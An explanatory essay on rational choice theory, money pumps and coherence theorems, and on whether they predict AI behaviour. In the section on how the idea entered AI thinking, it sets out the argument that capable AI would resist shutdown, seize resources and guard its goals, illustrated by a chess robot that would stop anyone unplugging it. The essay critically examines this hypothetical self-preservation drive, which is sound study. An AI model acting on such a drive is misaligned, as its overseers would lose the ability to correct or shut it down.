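# Do rational agents avoid defeating their own goals, and what does that predict about AI?

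## What does it mean for an agent to defeat its own goals?

Theories of rational choice describe an agent that has goals and picks its actions to serve them. The theories differ in their other requirements, but nearly all of them require that the agent not knowingly choose an option that is worse by its own standards when a better one is available. An agent that does so defeats its own goals. This report calls the claim that an agent meets this requirement the weak rationality assumption. Economists have long assumed this much, and usually far more, about people and firms. Since about 2007, some writers on artificial intelligence have used the same idea to predict that very capable AI systems would try to stay switched on, gather resources and protect their goals from change.

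### Agents, goals and beliefs

In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions to bring something about, and a goal is whatever the agent is trying to bring about. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whether it runs on neural nets, theorem provers or anything else. A preference is a comparison between two options. A belief is what the agent takes to be true, usually with some degree of confidence. A strategy is a plan for a series of choices.

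Expected utility puts the goals and the beliefs together. The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, starts from a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Half of 10 less half of 4 is 3, so the bet is worth £3 on average. Since people care about more than money, decision theorists replace the pounds with utilities, which are numbers for how desirable the agent finds each outcome. They also replace the coin's true chances with credences, the agent's own degrees of belief. The expected utility of an act *a* is then

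EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*s*) × U(*s*, *a*)

where *s* runs over the ways the world might be, Cr(*s*) is the agent's credence that the world is that way, and U(*s*, *a*) is the value to the agent of doing *a* in such a world. An agent maximises expected utility if it always picks the act with the highest total. It need not do any sums. For the purpose of prediction, as Bales points out, it is enough that the agent behaves as if it did them.

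A strategy is dominated when another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Choosing a dominated strategy is a mistake however the agent weighs those respects against each other. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) gives the example of Alice, who has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, which is three fewer apples than she started with and no more of anything else. If she wants apples at all, she would have done better to make no trades, however many apples an orange is worth to her.

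A sure loss is an avoidable loss that the agent suffers however events turn out. Inconsistent beliefs can lead to one. Yudkowsky imagines somebody who gives a coin a 60 per cent chance of landing heads and a 70 per cent chance of landing tails. Suppose someone offers this person 0.8 of an apple on heads and 0.8 of an apple on tails, in exchange for one apple. They value the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so they accept and lose a fifth of an apple whichever way the coin falls.

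An agent whose choices guarantee a loss has followed a dominated strategy, but following a dominated strategy does not always guarantee a loss. Suppose two insurance policies have the same price and coverage, except that one also covers theft. Buying the policy without theft coverage is a dominated choice, but it leaves the buyer worse off only if something is stolen.

### Three cents a round

The standard example of self-defeat is an agent with cyclic preferences. It prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and it will pay a cent to swap a fruit for one it prefers. Starting with an apple, it pays a cent to swap the apple for cherries, another to swap the cherries for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. It now has the fruit it began with and three cents less. Its preferences haven't changed, so it will accept the same trades again. If it started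 with a dollar, it could make thirty-three rounds and finish with an apple and one cent. Economists call such a series of trades a money pump.

The example works only if the agent cares about money, or about something that money stands for. Yudkowsky's version uses pizza toppings and a single penny, and he suggests in a footnote that the reader think of the penny as time spent moving the slices around. The agent's preferences must also stay fixed, and it must get nothing else out of the swaps. If it wanted a different fruit every hour, three cents might be a fair price for the variety. The example does not require a cunning trader. *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007) describes a driver who would rather be in San Francisco than Palo Alto, in Berkeley than San Francisco, and in Palo Alto than Berkeley. He drives in circles, wasting time and energy, even though no one profits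 from it.

No single swap is a mistake given the agent's preferences, because each time it gives up a cent for a fruit it prefers by at least that much. The loss comes from the series of swaps, so an agent that looks only one swap ahead can lose its whole dollar without ever knowingly choosing the worse option. An agent that foresees all three swaps can compare the full round with keeping the apple. The example also doesn't show which preference the agent should give up. Three fruits allow six strict rankings, and any of them would prevent the loss.

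### What self-defeat is not

Many choices look self-defeating but aren't, and the simplest case is a choice that turns out badly through bad luck. Someone who takes the £10 coin bet and sees tails loses £4, but the bet was worth taking given what she knew. Whether a choice is self-defeating depends on the information the agent had when making it.

False belief causes more confusion, because it ruins plans so reliably. Kolodny and Brunero (2013), in *Instrumental Rationality*, an entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, describe a drinker who wants a gin and tonic and reaches for a bottle that she thinks is gin but is actually petrol. Mixing the drink is a terrible way to get what she wants, but it fits her desires and beliefs. One of Omohundro's examples also seems to involve a false belief. A bird mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival, flew at it for hours,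 and came back every day for a month. Omohundro presents this as a case of a flawed preference system, but the bird's preferences look ordinary. It wanted rivals off its territory and wrongly believed that its reflection was one.

An agent can pursue goals that an observer dislikes without defeating its own. Hume saw nothing unreasonable in someone who would rather have the whole world destroyed than get a scratch on his finger. Even if Hume was wrong about reason, someone who acts on that preference is not working against himself. Kolodny and Brunero's madman, who wants to set off a nuclear war and presses the button that he knows will do it, causes harm by achieving his goal.

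Finally, an agent may give up one thing it values for another that it values more. Yudkowsky describes a case from a psychology experiment in which Robert, a hospital administrator, can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for a five-year-old or use the money elsewhere in the hospital. Most of the subjects were angry with Robert for even considering the question. Suppose he cares only about the number of lives saved, and that a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If the hospital can use ten machines, spending the money on them saves thirty people. Funding the transplant would then defeat Robert's own goal, even though refusing it means knowingly letting a child go without treatment.

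Kolodny and Brunero borrow an example of a man who truly defeats his own goal from the philosopher John Broome. The man knows that his hotel is on fire and that he can escape only through the open window. He intends to live, but he sits on the windowsill singing happily until the flames reach him. He has no false belief and no strange goal, and he gets nothing that he values more than his life. People do fail in this way, and Kolodny and Brunero mention rage, depression, distraction and grief among the causes. The weak rationality assumption rules out such failures, so it is not true of every agent by definition.

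### A ladder of assumptions

People who appeal to rationality in an argument may make assumptions of very different strength, so it helps to order those assumptions from weakest to strongest.

At a minimum, a rational agent does not knowingly choose a dominated strategy, or any other option it can see is worse by its own standards. This is the weak rationality assumption, and it is weak because it rules out only choices the agent knows are worse. A chess player who wants to win but walks into a forced mate he did not see has not violated it.

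A somewhat stronger assumption is that the agent takes the known means to its ends. Jonathan Way's *Instrumental Rationality*, another encyclopedia entry with that title, gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking and so would be rational to stop buying cigarettes. One more packet barely affects a smoker's lungs, so no single purchase need be worse by his own standards. But if he keeps buying packets after deciding to quit, he has an end and is taking no means to it. Kolodny and Brunero define the fault narrowly, as intending an end, believing that one will achieve it only if one intends a certain means, and not intending that means. A traveller who intends to go to Alaska but refuses to fly does not commit this fault if she thinks there is a boat.

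Coherence is a stronger requirement. All the agent's preferences and beliefs must fit together so that we can represent it as maximising expected utility, even in choices between options it may never face. Kiesewetter and Worsnip's *Structural Rationality* gives an example of three beliefs that conflict, though each could be reasonable on its own: that you are a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that you have overcooked the eggs. The fruit trader's preferences conflict in a similar way. Philosophers still dispute how much coherence an agent needs to avoid sure losses.

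The strictest standard is an agent that considers every option and weighs every consequence without error. Hardly anyone expects such an agent to exist. Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation in complicated problems. He suggests instead that a powerful machine's remaining lapses might be too subtle for humans to detect, so the machine would look coherent to us even though it wasn't perfectly coherent. This relies on the machine being much better than we are at spotting its errors.

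### What an agent ought to do and what it will do

Most philosophers agree that a person who keeps an end while refusing what she believes to be the necessary means has gone wrong somehow. According to Kolodny and Brunero, they disagree about what the fault is. Kant held that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means, so far as reason has decisive influence on him. Christine Korsgaard thinks that willing an end means committing oneself to it, so someone who will not take the means fails to keep her own commitment. Michael Bratman thinks such a person fails to govern herself. Joseph Raz thinks incoherence shows that a person's rational capacities are not working well, but that it does not follow that she always has a reason to be coherent.

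Cases of immoral goals give some support to Raz's caution. Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes he can do so only if he plans to kill his rival. If he were rationally required to intend the means, he would be rationally required to plan a murder. The common reply, which Broome helped to develop, is that the requirement leaves him a choice. He can intend the killing, give up the aim of staying in power, or revise his belief that staying in power depends on the killing. Any of these would make him coherent, and only moral reasons favor one over the others.

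None of this yet bears on what anyone will do. The singer in the burning hotel breaks the norm, if it is one, but that doesn't refute it, whereas a forecast that he would climb out of the window would have been wrong. Kant's skilled poisoner, by contrast, reliably takes the means to her end, and her neighbours should predict that she will, whatever they think she ought to do.

We can predict that AI systems will avoid defeating their own goals only if something finds and removes self-defeating behaviour in them. Bales discusses several candidates, such as human effort to build capable systems, competition that weeds out less capable ones, and the use of AI to improve AI. He doubts that these pressures would remove every weakness, since full immunity has drawbacks and many weaknesses would never matter. He is willing to consider the milder claim that development will tend to push AI systems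 towards avoiding sure losses, above all in situations they are likely to meet and where others might take advantage of them.

The word "capable" is also ambiguous. If a capable agent is one that is good at achieving its goals, then it is almost true by definition that capable agents rarely defeat their own goals. The substantive question is whether the systems companies build will be capable in that sense or only good at many tasks.

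### How the idea came into thinking about AI

Omohundro made the argument at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in September 2007 and in a paper, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007). He relied on the theory of rational choice under uncertainty, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had worked out in the 1940s. They and those who extended it always started from axioms that a rational agent was supposed to accept. Omohundro saw a problem with applying this to machines, since it is hard to argue that an AI system that evolved in some complicated way must obey a given list of axioms. He thought it much stronger to argue that breaking them would leave the system with vulnerabilities, which he defined as things that burn up an agent's resources with no benefit from the agent's own perspective.

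Omohundro argued that a self-improving system would remove its vulnerabilities and come to resemble the rational agent of economics textbooks. Almost whatever it wanted, such an agent would use resources efficiently, preserve itself, acquire more resources and look for new ways to get what it wanted. At a conference in Memphis in March 2008, he illustrated this with a chess robot. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, even though no programmer gave it a wish to survive. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, calls these drives tendencies that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts them.

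The metaphor of shooting oneself in the foot comes from Yudkowsky, who says of losing a penny over pizza that "I have shot myself in the foot". He also makes the sweeping claim that a large family of theorems all connect avoiding such blunders with some kind of coherence, but he says in a footnote that nothing in the essay is what a mathematician would consider a proof.

Put together, the argument from no self-defeat to predictions about AI runs roughly like this:

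1. A sufficiently capable AI system will not knowingly defeat its own goals.
2. An agent that avoids defeating its own goals has coherent preferences, and so behaves as if it were maximising expected utility.
3. For almost any goals that such an agent might have, it will do better if it keeps running, holds more resources and keeps its goals as they are.
4. So a sufficiently capable AI system will tend to seek these things, unless something in its goals tells against them.

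Only the opening premise is the weak rationality assumption, restated as a prediction. The step to coherent preferences climbs two rungs of the ladder at once, so it needs its own argument. The premise about survival and resources concerns the agent's goals and situation, which can't be derived from its rationality. Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to avoid being unplugged because its goal is to win as many games as it can, for as long as it can. An equally rational robot that wanted only to find the best move in the current position would have no reason to care about being unplugged once it had moved.

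## Why can the same action be self-defeating for one agent and sensible for another?

Two chess robots may be equally rational, yet one may resist being unplugged and the other may not care, because they want different things. The trader who swaps fruit in a circle is a less obvious example, because what it wants from the fruit determines whether it loses anything.

Bales describes an agent that trades an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time. This need not be a money pump, because the agent may care about when it has each item. Perhaps it prefers a banana to an apple at time 1, a carrot to a banana at time 2, and an apple to a carrot at time 3. These preferences contain no cycle, because an apple at time 1 and an apple at time 3 are different outcomes.

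Suppose this agent values the right item at each time at five pence and anything else at nothing. The three swaps bring it fifteen pence worth of food for three pence, a net gain of twelve. If it kept its apple throughout, it would pay nothing but gain only five pence, from having an apple at time 3. Trading therefore leaves it seven pence better off. Someone who watched the swaps without knowing the agent's tastes couldn't tell whether it was being exploited or buying what it wanted.

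### The robot that twitches

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah showed in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that the same move works for any behaviour. He was answering the argument that a very intelligent system must look like an expected utility maximiser and is therefore dangerous.

His construction begins with the agent's policy, the rule that fixes which action it takes after every possible history. A history *h* is the full sequence of observations and actions up to the present. Now define a utility function for the agent as follows:

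U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The agent always does what its policy prescribes, so it collects 1 at every step. No other action would bring more than 1, so the agent seems to maximise U perfectly. The construction works equally well for any policy, brilliant or idiotic.

One of Shah's examples is a robot that always twitches, whatever has happened before. We can describe it as maximising expected utility by using a utility function that assigns 1 to each twitch and 0 to anything else. Nobody can money-pump it either, because it never agrees to a trade. Yet it does not seem to want anything. Grace (2021) describes a goal-directed system as one that consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, and the robot does not do this.

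The construction can fail if the robot can stop working. Suppose its battery will last ten more steps. If it twitches until the battery dies, it collects 10. If it spent the next step plugging itself in, it would get 0 for that step, but it could then twitch a hundred more times and collect 100. Plugging in therefore scores higher under U than twitching to the end, so a robot that only twitches isn't maximising U. We can fix this by keeping utility at 0 for ever once the agent has departed from its policy. The robot would then collect nothing after plugging itself in, so twitching until the battery dies would be the best it could do. If the robot could never stop working, Shah's original version would be enough, because a departure would lose it 1 and gain it nothing.

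Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, had already used a version with this feature to show that some reward function would make an agent behave as its users intend. They rewarded the agent every few steps if and only if its history was one in which it behaved well. An agent that maximises this reward behaves well by construction. They called the example trivial and warned that people might be unable to teach a machine such a reward from a reasonable amount of feedback.

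A robot that wants to twitch as many times as possible has a reason to guard its power supply, and perhaps to stop people from switching it off, while a robot that simply twitches does not. The two behave in exactly the same way until the battery runs low.

Shah adds that such a robot could even be intelligent, in the sense of accurately predicting how the world would respond to its actions, as long as those predictions didn't affect what it did. He agrees that nobody would build one, but that is a fact about the people who build machines and doesn't follow from the theory of rational choice.

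### What the construction proves

If there are no limits on which goals we may attribute to an agent, then "it does not defeat its own goals" rules out no behaviour, because whatever the agent did served some goal perfectly. Bales concludes that we cannot predict anything about what an AI system will do from the fact alone that it will behave as if it maximised expected utility. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* reaches the same conclusion by considering a single observed history, since the agent might rate that history above all others.

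This doesn't make self-defeat impossible. The man who sits singing on the windowsill of his burning hotel scores perfectly on Shah's utility function. A goal of singing until the flames arrive would fit his behaviour exactly, but he intended to live, not to do that. The weak rationality assumption has content whenever an agent's goals are more than a summary of what it did. We can infer people's goals from what they tell us, what they did last week, and our own experience of wanting things. We usually have less evidence about an unfamiliar machine's goals, so the objection weakens predictions about AI the most.

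Even with the construction, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory rules out some behavior if the outcomes are fixed in advance. A small test is to have an agent choose from each pair among an apple, a banana and some cherries. Its choices could form eight patterns. Six match a ranking, and the other two are cycles, which the theory rules out. Adding gambles between the fruits rules out much more. This kind of test fails if we treat whole histories of the world as the outcomes, because no history happens twice. An agent that picks the apple today and the banana tomorrow has chosen between different pairs of histories, so its choices can never be shown to contradict each other.

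Beliefs create a similar problem. Someone who wants only to be rich may burn his savings because he believes that banknotes turn to gold in a fire. Bales points out that even if we limit the goals we attribute to an agent, we can still explain any behaviour if we are free to attribute any beliefs to it. He suggests assuming that advanced systems would be fairly well calibrated, meaning that things they think 70 per cent likely would happen about 70 per cent of the time.

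Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, accepted Shah's central argument but doubted that Yudkowsky had meant to prove the claim it disputes, that intelligent systems must have goals. On Kosoy's reading, he meant only that expected utility is the right way to model a system that does have goals. That seems a fair defence of the theory, and Shah agrees that the theory describes how an agent with goals should think. But this reading makes the theory much less useful for forecasting. The argument that agents who avoid self-defeat will seek survival and resources assumes that these help with almost any goal, and the twitching robot shows how much depends on what counts as a goal. The theory assumes that a system has goals, so a separate argument is needed to show that AI systems will have goals of the relevant sort.

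### Goals about states and goals about histories

The most natural way to limit an agent's goals is to require them to concern only the state of the world at a given moment, not how it came about. This restriction seems to be implicit in the usual money pump examples. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, examines it in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). In his example, which resembles Omohundro's driver, an agent pays $50 for each leg of a trip from San Francisco to San Jose, on to Berkeley and back to San Francisco. The agent has wasted $150 if it cares only about which city it is in and how much money it has, but if it cares about the sequence of events, it may have paid for the trip because it likes going round the bay.

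Ngo thinks restricting goals to states of the world excludes too many ordinary ones. Suppose you want to write a book that at least one person will read every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world in the final year won't settle whether you succeeded, because the records may be missing or forged. Or suppose you want to play a great song from start to finish. You wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing you had played the rest. People who keep promises or refuse to lie also seem to care about what they do along the way, not just the outcome.

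The restriction also excludes less than it seems to. The traveller who returns to San Francisco is a little older, has new memories and may be sunburnt, so strictly speaking she is in a new state. An agent that cared enough about such details could circle the bay for ever without contradicting itself. We would normally judge that the sunburn doesn't matter, but no theorem requires the agent to agree. An agent that was indifferent between all states could also do anything, since each of its choices would be as good as any other.

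Ngo concluded that it would be better to stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and to speak instead of goal-directedness, which is openly a matter of judgement. He has since said that he is no longer confident that his two definitions, one based on states and one on whole histories, are useful, though he stands by the essay's overall argument.

A restriction between the two may be possible. We could put two histories in the same group unless they differ in a way that is likely to matter to some person, company or selection process. Nobody cares whether a robot twitches left-right-right or right-left-right, so we couldn't say that its goal was the sequence it happened to follow. Reading a book for a thousand years and playing a whole song would still count as goals. This seems to me the best version of the restriction, but it relies on a premise about what matters to people and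 selection processes.

### Simplicity and training

Another proposal is to attribute only simple goals. Bales suggests that advanced systems might have such goals because simple utility functions take less computation and because successful agents may tend to favour simplicity in general. Shah makes a related point about a system that maximises an explicit utility function it contains. A function that someone can write down must be fairly simple, so he expects that such a system would usually behave as though it had a recognisable goal.

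A preference for simple goals excludes some of the odder agents. One of Shah's examples follows a policy that assigns a random action to every possible history. If the agent can make any of ten observations at each step, there are 10^100 possible sequences of a hundred observations. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no machine could store a separate random entry for each. But the preference doesn't exclude the constantly twitching robot, because few goals are simpler than twitching. Nor does it exclude another of Shah's agents, which always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter A. So we can't conclude that an agent cares about the world around it just because its goal is simple.

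Evidence about training could be more informative, and it bears most directly on actual machines. If companies build future systems with methods developed from today's, research on today's methods may show which goals those systems are likely to acquire. Training that scores an agent on results would presumably penalise it for spending resources only to end up where it started. This gives some reason to expect outcome goals, which are about how the world turns out rather than which actions the agent takes on the way.

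It also takes away much of the argument's original appeal. Bales observes that people had hoped to predict the behaviour of advanced AI from minimal assumptions, but now they must first put substantial knowledge of the systems into the model. He asks whether that knowledge might be more useful than the formal theory. He would still keep expected utility as one model among several, alongside game theory and looser ideas about goals. That seems reasonable, provided that nobody treats an assumption built into the model as a finding.

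### When is a difference worth caring about?

Philosophers debated redescription well before AI researchers did. In Broome's example, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Cities bore him and mountains frighten him, but he thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone to the mountains. If we treat staying at home as two options, one cowardly and one not, his preferences form an ordinary ranking. He most prefers staying at home when it isn't cowardly, then visiting Rome, then mountaineering, then staying at home when it is cowardly.

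Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, compares Maurice with an investor named Herb. Herb wants only the highest return, yet he prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. We can remove the cycle in the same way, by treating Fiat shares chosen over Renault and Fiat shares turned down for Volkswagen as different outcomes. But Herb's choices make no sense given what he wants. If we can excuse his preferences this way, we can excuse anyone's, and the ban on cyclic preferences no longer rules anything out.

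Broome proposed distinguishing two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. On this view cowardice can justify Maurice's preferences, but the name of the other share on offer can't justify Herb's. Filipović objects that it is hard to tell which differences qualify. If Maurice stayed home and watched a documentary about mountains, he might feel silly for having turned down the real ones. To decide whether feeling silly justifies a preference, we must already know whether he can reasonably treat that evening as different from any other evening at home, which is what Broome's principle was supposed to settle.

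The philosopher James Dreier looked to the agent's own reasons. According to Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, Dreier would ask Maurice whether he cares about the relation between going mountaineering and staying at home. Maurice's preferences would be irrational if he hadn't noticed that they went in a circle, or had noticed and didn't care. Dreier would also ask about choices that Maurice could never face, such as one between going mountaineering and staying at home after turning down Rome. Mamou replies that the answers are sometimes evidence of an agent's rationality but can't establish it. One of Mamou's counterexamples is Mauricette, who has the same cycle of preferences for a different reason. Staying at home makes her feel nothing special, but going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick.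 She seems as reasonable as Maurice but fails the test that he passes, because the comparison it uses has nothing to do with her reason.

I think Dreier asked the better question for prediction. Broome asked which preferences are rational, and he was willing to call some irrational whatever else the agent wanted. But an AI system might care about a difference that no sensible person would care about. If we left that difference out of our description because it couldn't justify a preference, we would predict the system's behaviour wrongly. We need to know which differences affect its choices, including choices it hasn't yet made.

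### What the agent knows, what it can do, and who is about

Even when we know an agent's goals, we can't judge an action without knowing the alternatives. Mamou discusses an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a guest chooses one of two pieces of fruit and leaves the other for the host. The guest chooses a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely chooses the small apple over the big one. The choices look cyclic, but taking the big apple means something different when it leaves the host with the small one.

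The agent's knowledge also matters, because the weak rationality assumption doesn't cover mistakes made in ignorance. If a motorist queues on a blocked road because she doesn't know about a clear side street, giving her a map would change what we should expect her to do.

Cyclic preferences also harm an agent only if it actually faces the choices they concern. Bales points out that to exploit them, someone would usually have to know about them, want to profit from them and be able to offer the right trades. If an AI system had cyclic preferences about a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral could exploit them. Sometimes ordinary events cause the same losses without a trader, as they did for Omohundro's driver. But a flaw that would ruin an agent in a busy market might never harm it on a desert island, so whether the flaw is worth repairing depends on where the agent will be.

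### Burning £200

Clara wants to live comfortably for as long as she can and values money only for what it buys. She burns £200 in notes. She doesn't need the heat, she gets no pleasure from it, and nobody is watching. She could have kept the notes and been £200 richer, with everything else the same. If she knows this, burning the money defeats her own goals.

Burning the notes makes sense if she is in a mountain hut in a snowstorm, with damp firewood and no other dry paper. She thinks a fire would cut her risk of dying in the night from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, which is well worth £200 to someone who wants a long life. But if she also has an old newspaper in her rucksack that would light the fire just as well, and she remembers it, burning the notes defeats her own goals again. If she has forgotten the newspaper, she has made an expensive mistake, but she hasn't knowingly chosen the worse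 option.

In a third case, Clara receives a convincing hoax letter, supposedly from her bank, telling her that her genuine notes are counterfeit, that keeping them is a crime, and that she must burn them at once. She burns them and ends up £200 poorer, as she did on the first evening. But this time she was trying to stay out of prison, and burning the notes was a sensible way to do that given what she believed. The verdict might change again if a rival were watching, because burning money can sometimes influence what a rival does.

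These verdicts all depend on what Clara wants. If she had wanted above all to see £200 burn, the first evening would have been a success.

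## How much consistency does an agent need to avoid sure losses?

Omohundro and Yudkowsky thought an agent's preferences must be completely consistent for it to avoid sure losses, and writers on AI have cited half a dozen theorems in support. The theorems are correct, but most of them aren't about losses, and the arguments that try to connect them to losses depend on how the agent plans ahead.

### The four axioms

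Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, so a guaranteed outcome is a lottery with one entry. The theorem has four axioms.

Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent can violate this even if it always picks something when it has to choose. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, gives an example in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Suppose a woman can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and she prefers neither to the other. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. If she still has no preference with the dollar added, she has a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

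Transitivity requires that if an agent finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then the agent finds X at least as good as Z. Suppose a coffee drinker can't taste a single grain of sugar. He is indifferent between a cup with no sugar and a cup with one grain, between one grain and two, and so on up to a thousand. If he prefers the unsweetened cup to the thousand-grain cup, he violates transitivity.

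Independence requires that if an agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance *p* of X to the same chance of Y, as long as it gets the same thing in both cases if it loses. Someone who would rather have a week in Rome than a week in Paris should prefer a raffle ticket for Rome to a ticket with the same chance of winning Paris, since a losing ticket gets her nothing in either raffle.

If an agent ranks three options X, Y and Z from best to worst, continuity requires it to prefer some gamble between X and Z over Y, and to prefer Y over some other gamble between X and Z. If the options are £2, £1 and death, the agent must be willing to accept some sufficiently small risk of death to get £2 instead of £1. People seem to accept such a risk when they cross a busy road to save a pound on their shopping.

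The theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The preferences determine this function except for its zero and unit, which can be chosen freely, as with temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Thornley points out that trades and losses appear nowhere in the theorem. By the theorem, an agent is an expected utility maximiser if and only if it satisfies all the axioms, but this gives no reason to expect that an agent will satisfy them. To show that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid losses, someone has to show that violating any one of the axioms leads to a loss. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson made a thorough attempt in his book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), but his arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness.

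### Two theorems that do mention losses

Suppose an agent bets at the odds its degrees of belief imply. The Dutch book theorems show that someone can sell it a set of bets with a guaranteed overall loss if and only if those beliefs break the laws of probability. The person who bet apples on both sides of a coin was a simple example of such a loss.

An agent can also face a sure loss if it changes its beliefs in a way that doesn't match what it earlier thought the evidence would support. Suppose a woman thinks rain tomorrow is 50 per cent likely, and that if it rains, the village fete is 60 per cent likely to be cancelled. But if she sees rain, she will lower the 60 to 40 for no good reason. A bookmaker sells her a ticket for 60p that pays £1 if the fete is cancelled, with a refund if it stays dry. He also sells her a ticket for 5p that pays 10p if it rains. If it rains, he buys back the first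 ticket for 40p, which she now thinks is fair. She loses 20p on that ticket and gains 5p on the other, so she is 15p down. If it stays dry, she is 5p down. She could have avoided the sure loss by keeping her estimate at 60 per cent when she saw rain.

None of this constrains what she wants. She could have perfectly good probabilities and cyclic preferences between fruits.

The complete class theorem comes closer to supporting the argument about AI. Roughly, an agent's policy is not dominated by any other if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the possible circumstances.

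Suppose someone can leave home with an umbrella, with a hat or with nothing. The umbrella is worth 6 to her in rain and 4 in sunshine, the hat 2 and 5, and going without 0 and 10. Neither alternative is better than the hat in both kinds of weather. But if she tosses a coin between the umbrella and nothing, she averages 3 in rain and 7 in sunshine, which is better than the hat in both. The hat also never has the highest expected utility, because it beats the umbrella only if the chance of rain is below 20 per cent and beats going without only if the chance is above about 71 per cent. If she couldn't randomise, no available policy would dominate the hat, but it would still never be the best choice.

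The example also begins with numbers for how much she values each outcome. Only an agent that can already compare all the outcomes has such numbers, so the theorem assumes completeness and transitivity. It is a good argument for acting on consistent probabilities if an agent has both properties, but it can't show that an agent will have them.

### From no money pumps to no cycles

Shah replied to Thornley with a small theorem showing that an agent who can't be money-pumped must be consistent to some extent. Take a finite set of situations, and let *m*(*x*, *y*) be the amount the agent would pay to move from situation *x* to situation *y*. A negative amount means it would have to receive money. A money pump is a round trip on which the agent's payments add up to more than zero.

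Suppose no money pump exists, and the agent would pay something to move from *x* to *y* and something to move from *y* to *z*. Then *m*(*z*, *x*) must be negative. If it were zero or more, the sum

*m*(*x*, *y*) + *m*(*y*, *z*) + *m*(*z*, *x*)

would be positive, and the round trip from *x* back to *x* would be a money pump. The same sum works for a cycle of any length. If an agent would pay for every step of a cycle, the payments are all positive and so is their total. An agent that nobody can pump therefore has no cycles.

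The proof also shows how much the agent must demand to go back. If it would pay two cents for the first move and three for the second, it must demand at least five. But it doesn't follow that the agent would pay anything to go straight from *x* to *z*. It might demand a dollar for that move, and nobody could profit from that.

Shah acknowledged that the set-up assumes the agent has a price for every move, its prices don't change over time, and somebody is there to offer the trades. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that it rules out only cycles of strict preference, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's axiom also covers indifference.

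Money pumps can also exploit agents in some of these further cases. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, each by more than a dollar, but is indifferent between X and Z. It starts with Z, pays a dollar to trade it for Y, and pays another dollar to trade Y for X. Someone then offers it Z plus a dollar in exchange for X. It accepts, because it considers Z alone as good as X. It now has Z again and one dollar less than it started with.

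If the agent has a preferential gap between X and Z, the money pump is less reliable. A commenter on Thornley's essay proposed letting the agent choose between X and Z, then offering to move it from Z to Y for a penny and from Y to X for another. An agent that picked Z would end up with X less two pence, when it could have had X for nothing. Thornley replied that an agent which foresaw the later trades would take X at once. The commenter then added a charge of one penny for taking X at the start. The agent would pay the penny to avoid losing two in the later trades, even though it might happily have taken Z if no trades were to follow.

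Thornley was inclined to call this behaviour irrational, but the agent does not end up with anything it likes less than another option it had. He also conceded that the original money pump seems to work on an agent that doesn't know which trades are coming, and that he had become less sure that advanced AI systems would know. So the case for full transitivity depends partly on how well we expect these systems to foresee the trades they will be offered.

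### The egg, the album and the missing dollar

The standard money pump against incomplete preferences has two steps. A is the egg, B is the album, and A-minus is the egg less a dollar. The agent prefers A to A-minus but has a gap between A and B and another between B and A-minus.

1. At the first step, the agent can keep A or give it up and go on.
2. At the second step, it can take B or take A-minus.

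The agent doesn't prefer A to B, so it may give up A and go on to the second choice. It doesn't prefer B to A-minus, so it may then take A-minus. If it does both, it has lost a dollar that it could have kept by doing nothing, even though it knew about both choices from the start.

But its preferences don't force it to lose the dollar. It could keep A, or go on to take B. Thornley therefore proposes that agents with gaps never choose an option they like less than one they have already turned down. An agent that has given up A won't take A-minus, so it takes B. It doesn't have to change its preferences to do this, because it never preferred A-minus to B.

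Thornley argues that the policy won't make an agent go against its preferences in other trees, provided the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming, and can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down A and now has to choose between P and Q. P is worse than A, so the policy requires it to take Q. This would go against its preferences only if it preferred P to Q. But then Q would also be worse than A, by transitivity, and an agent that looked ahead would have kept A because both later options were worse. The argument extends to trees with more than three outcomes.

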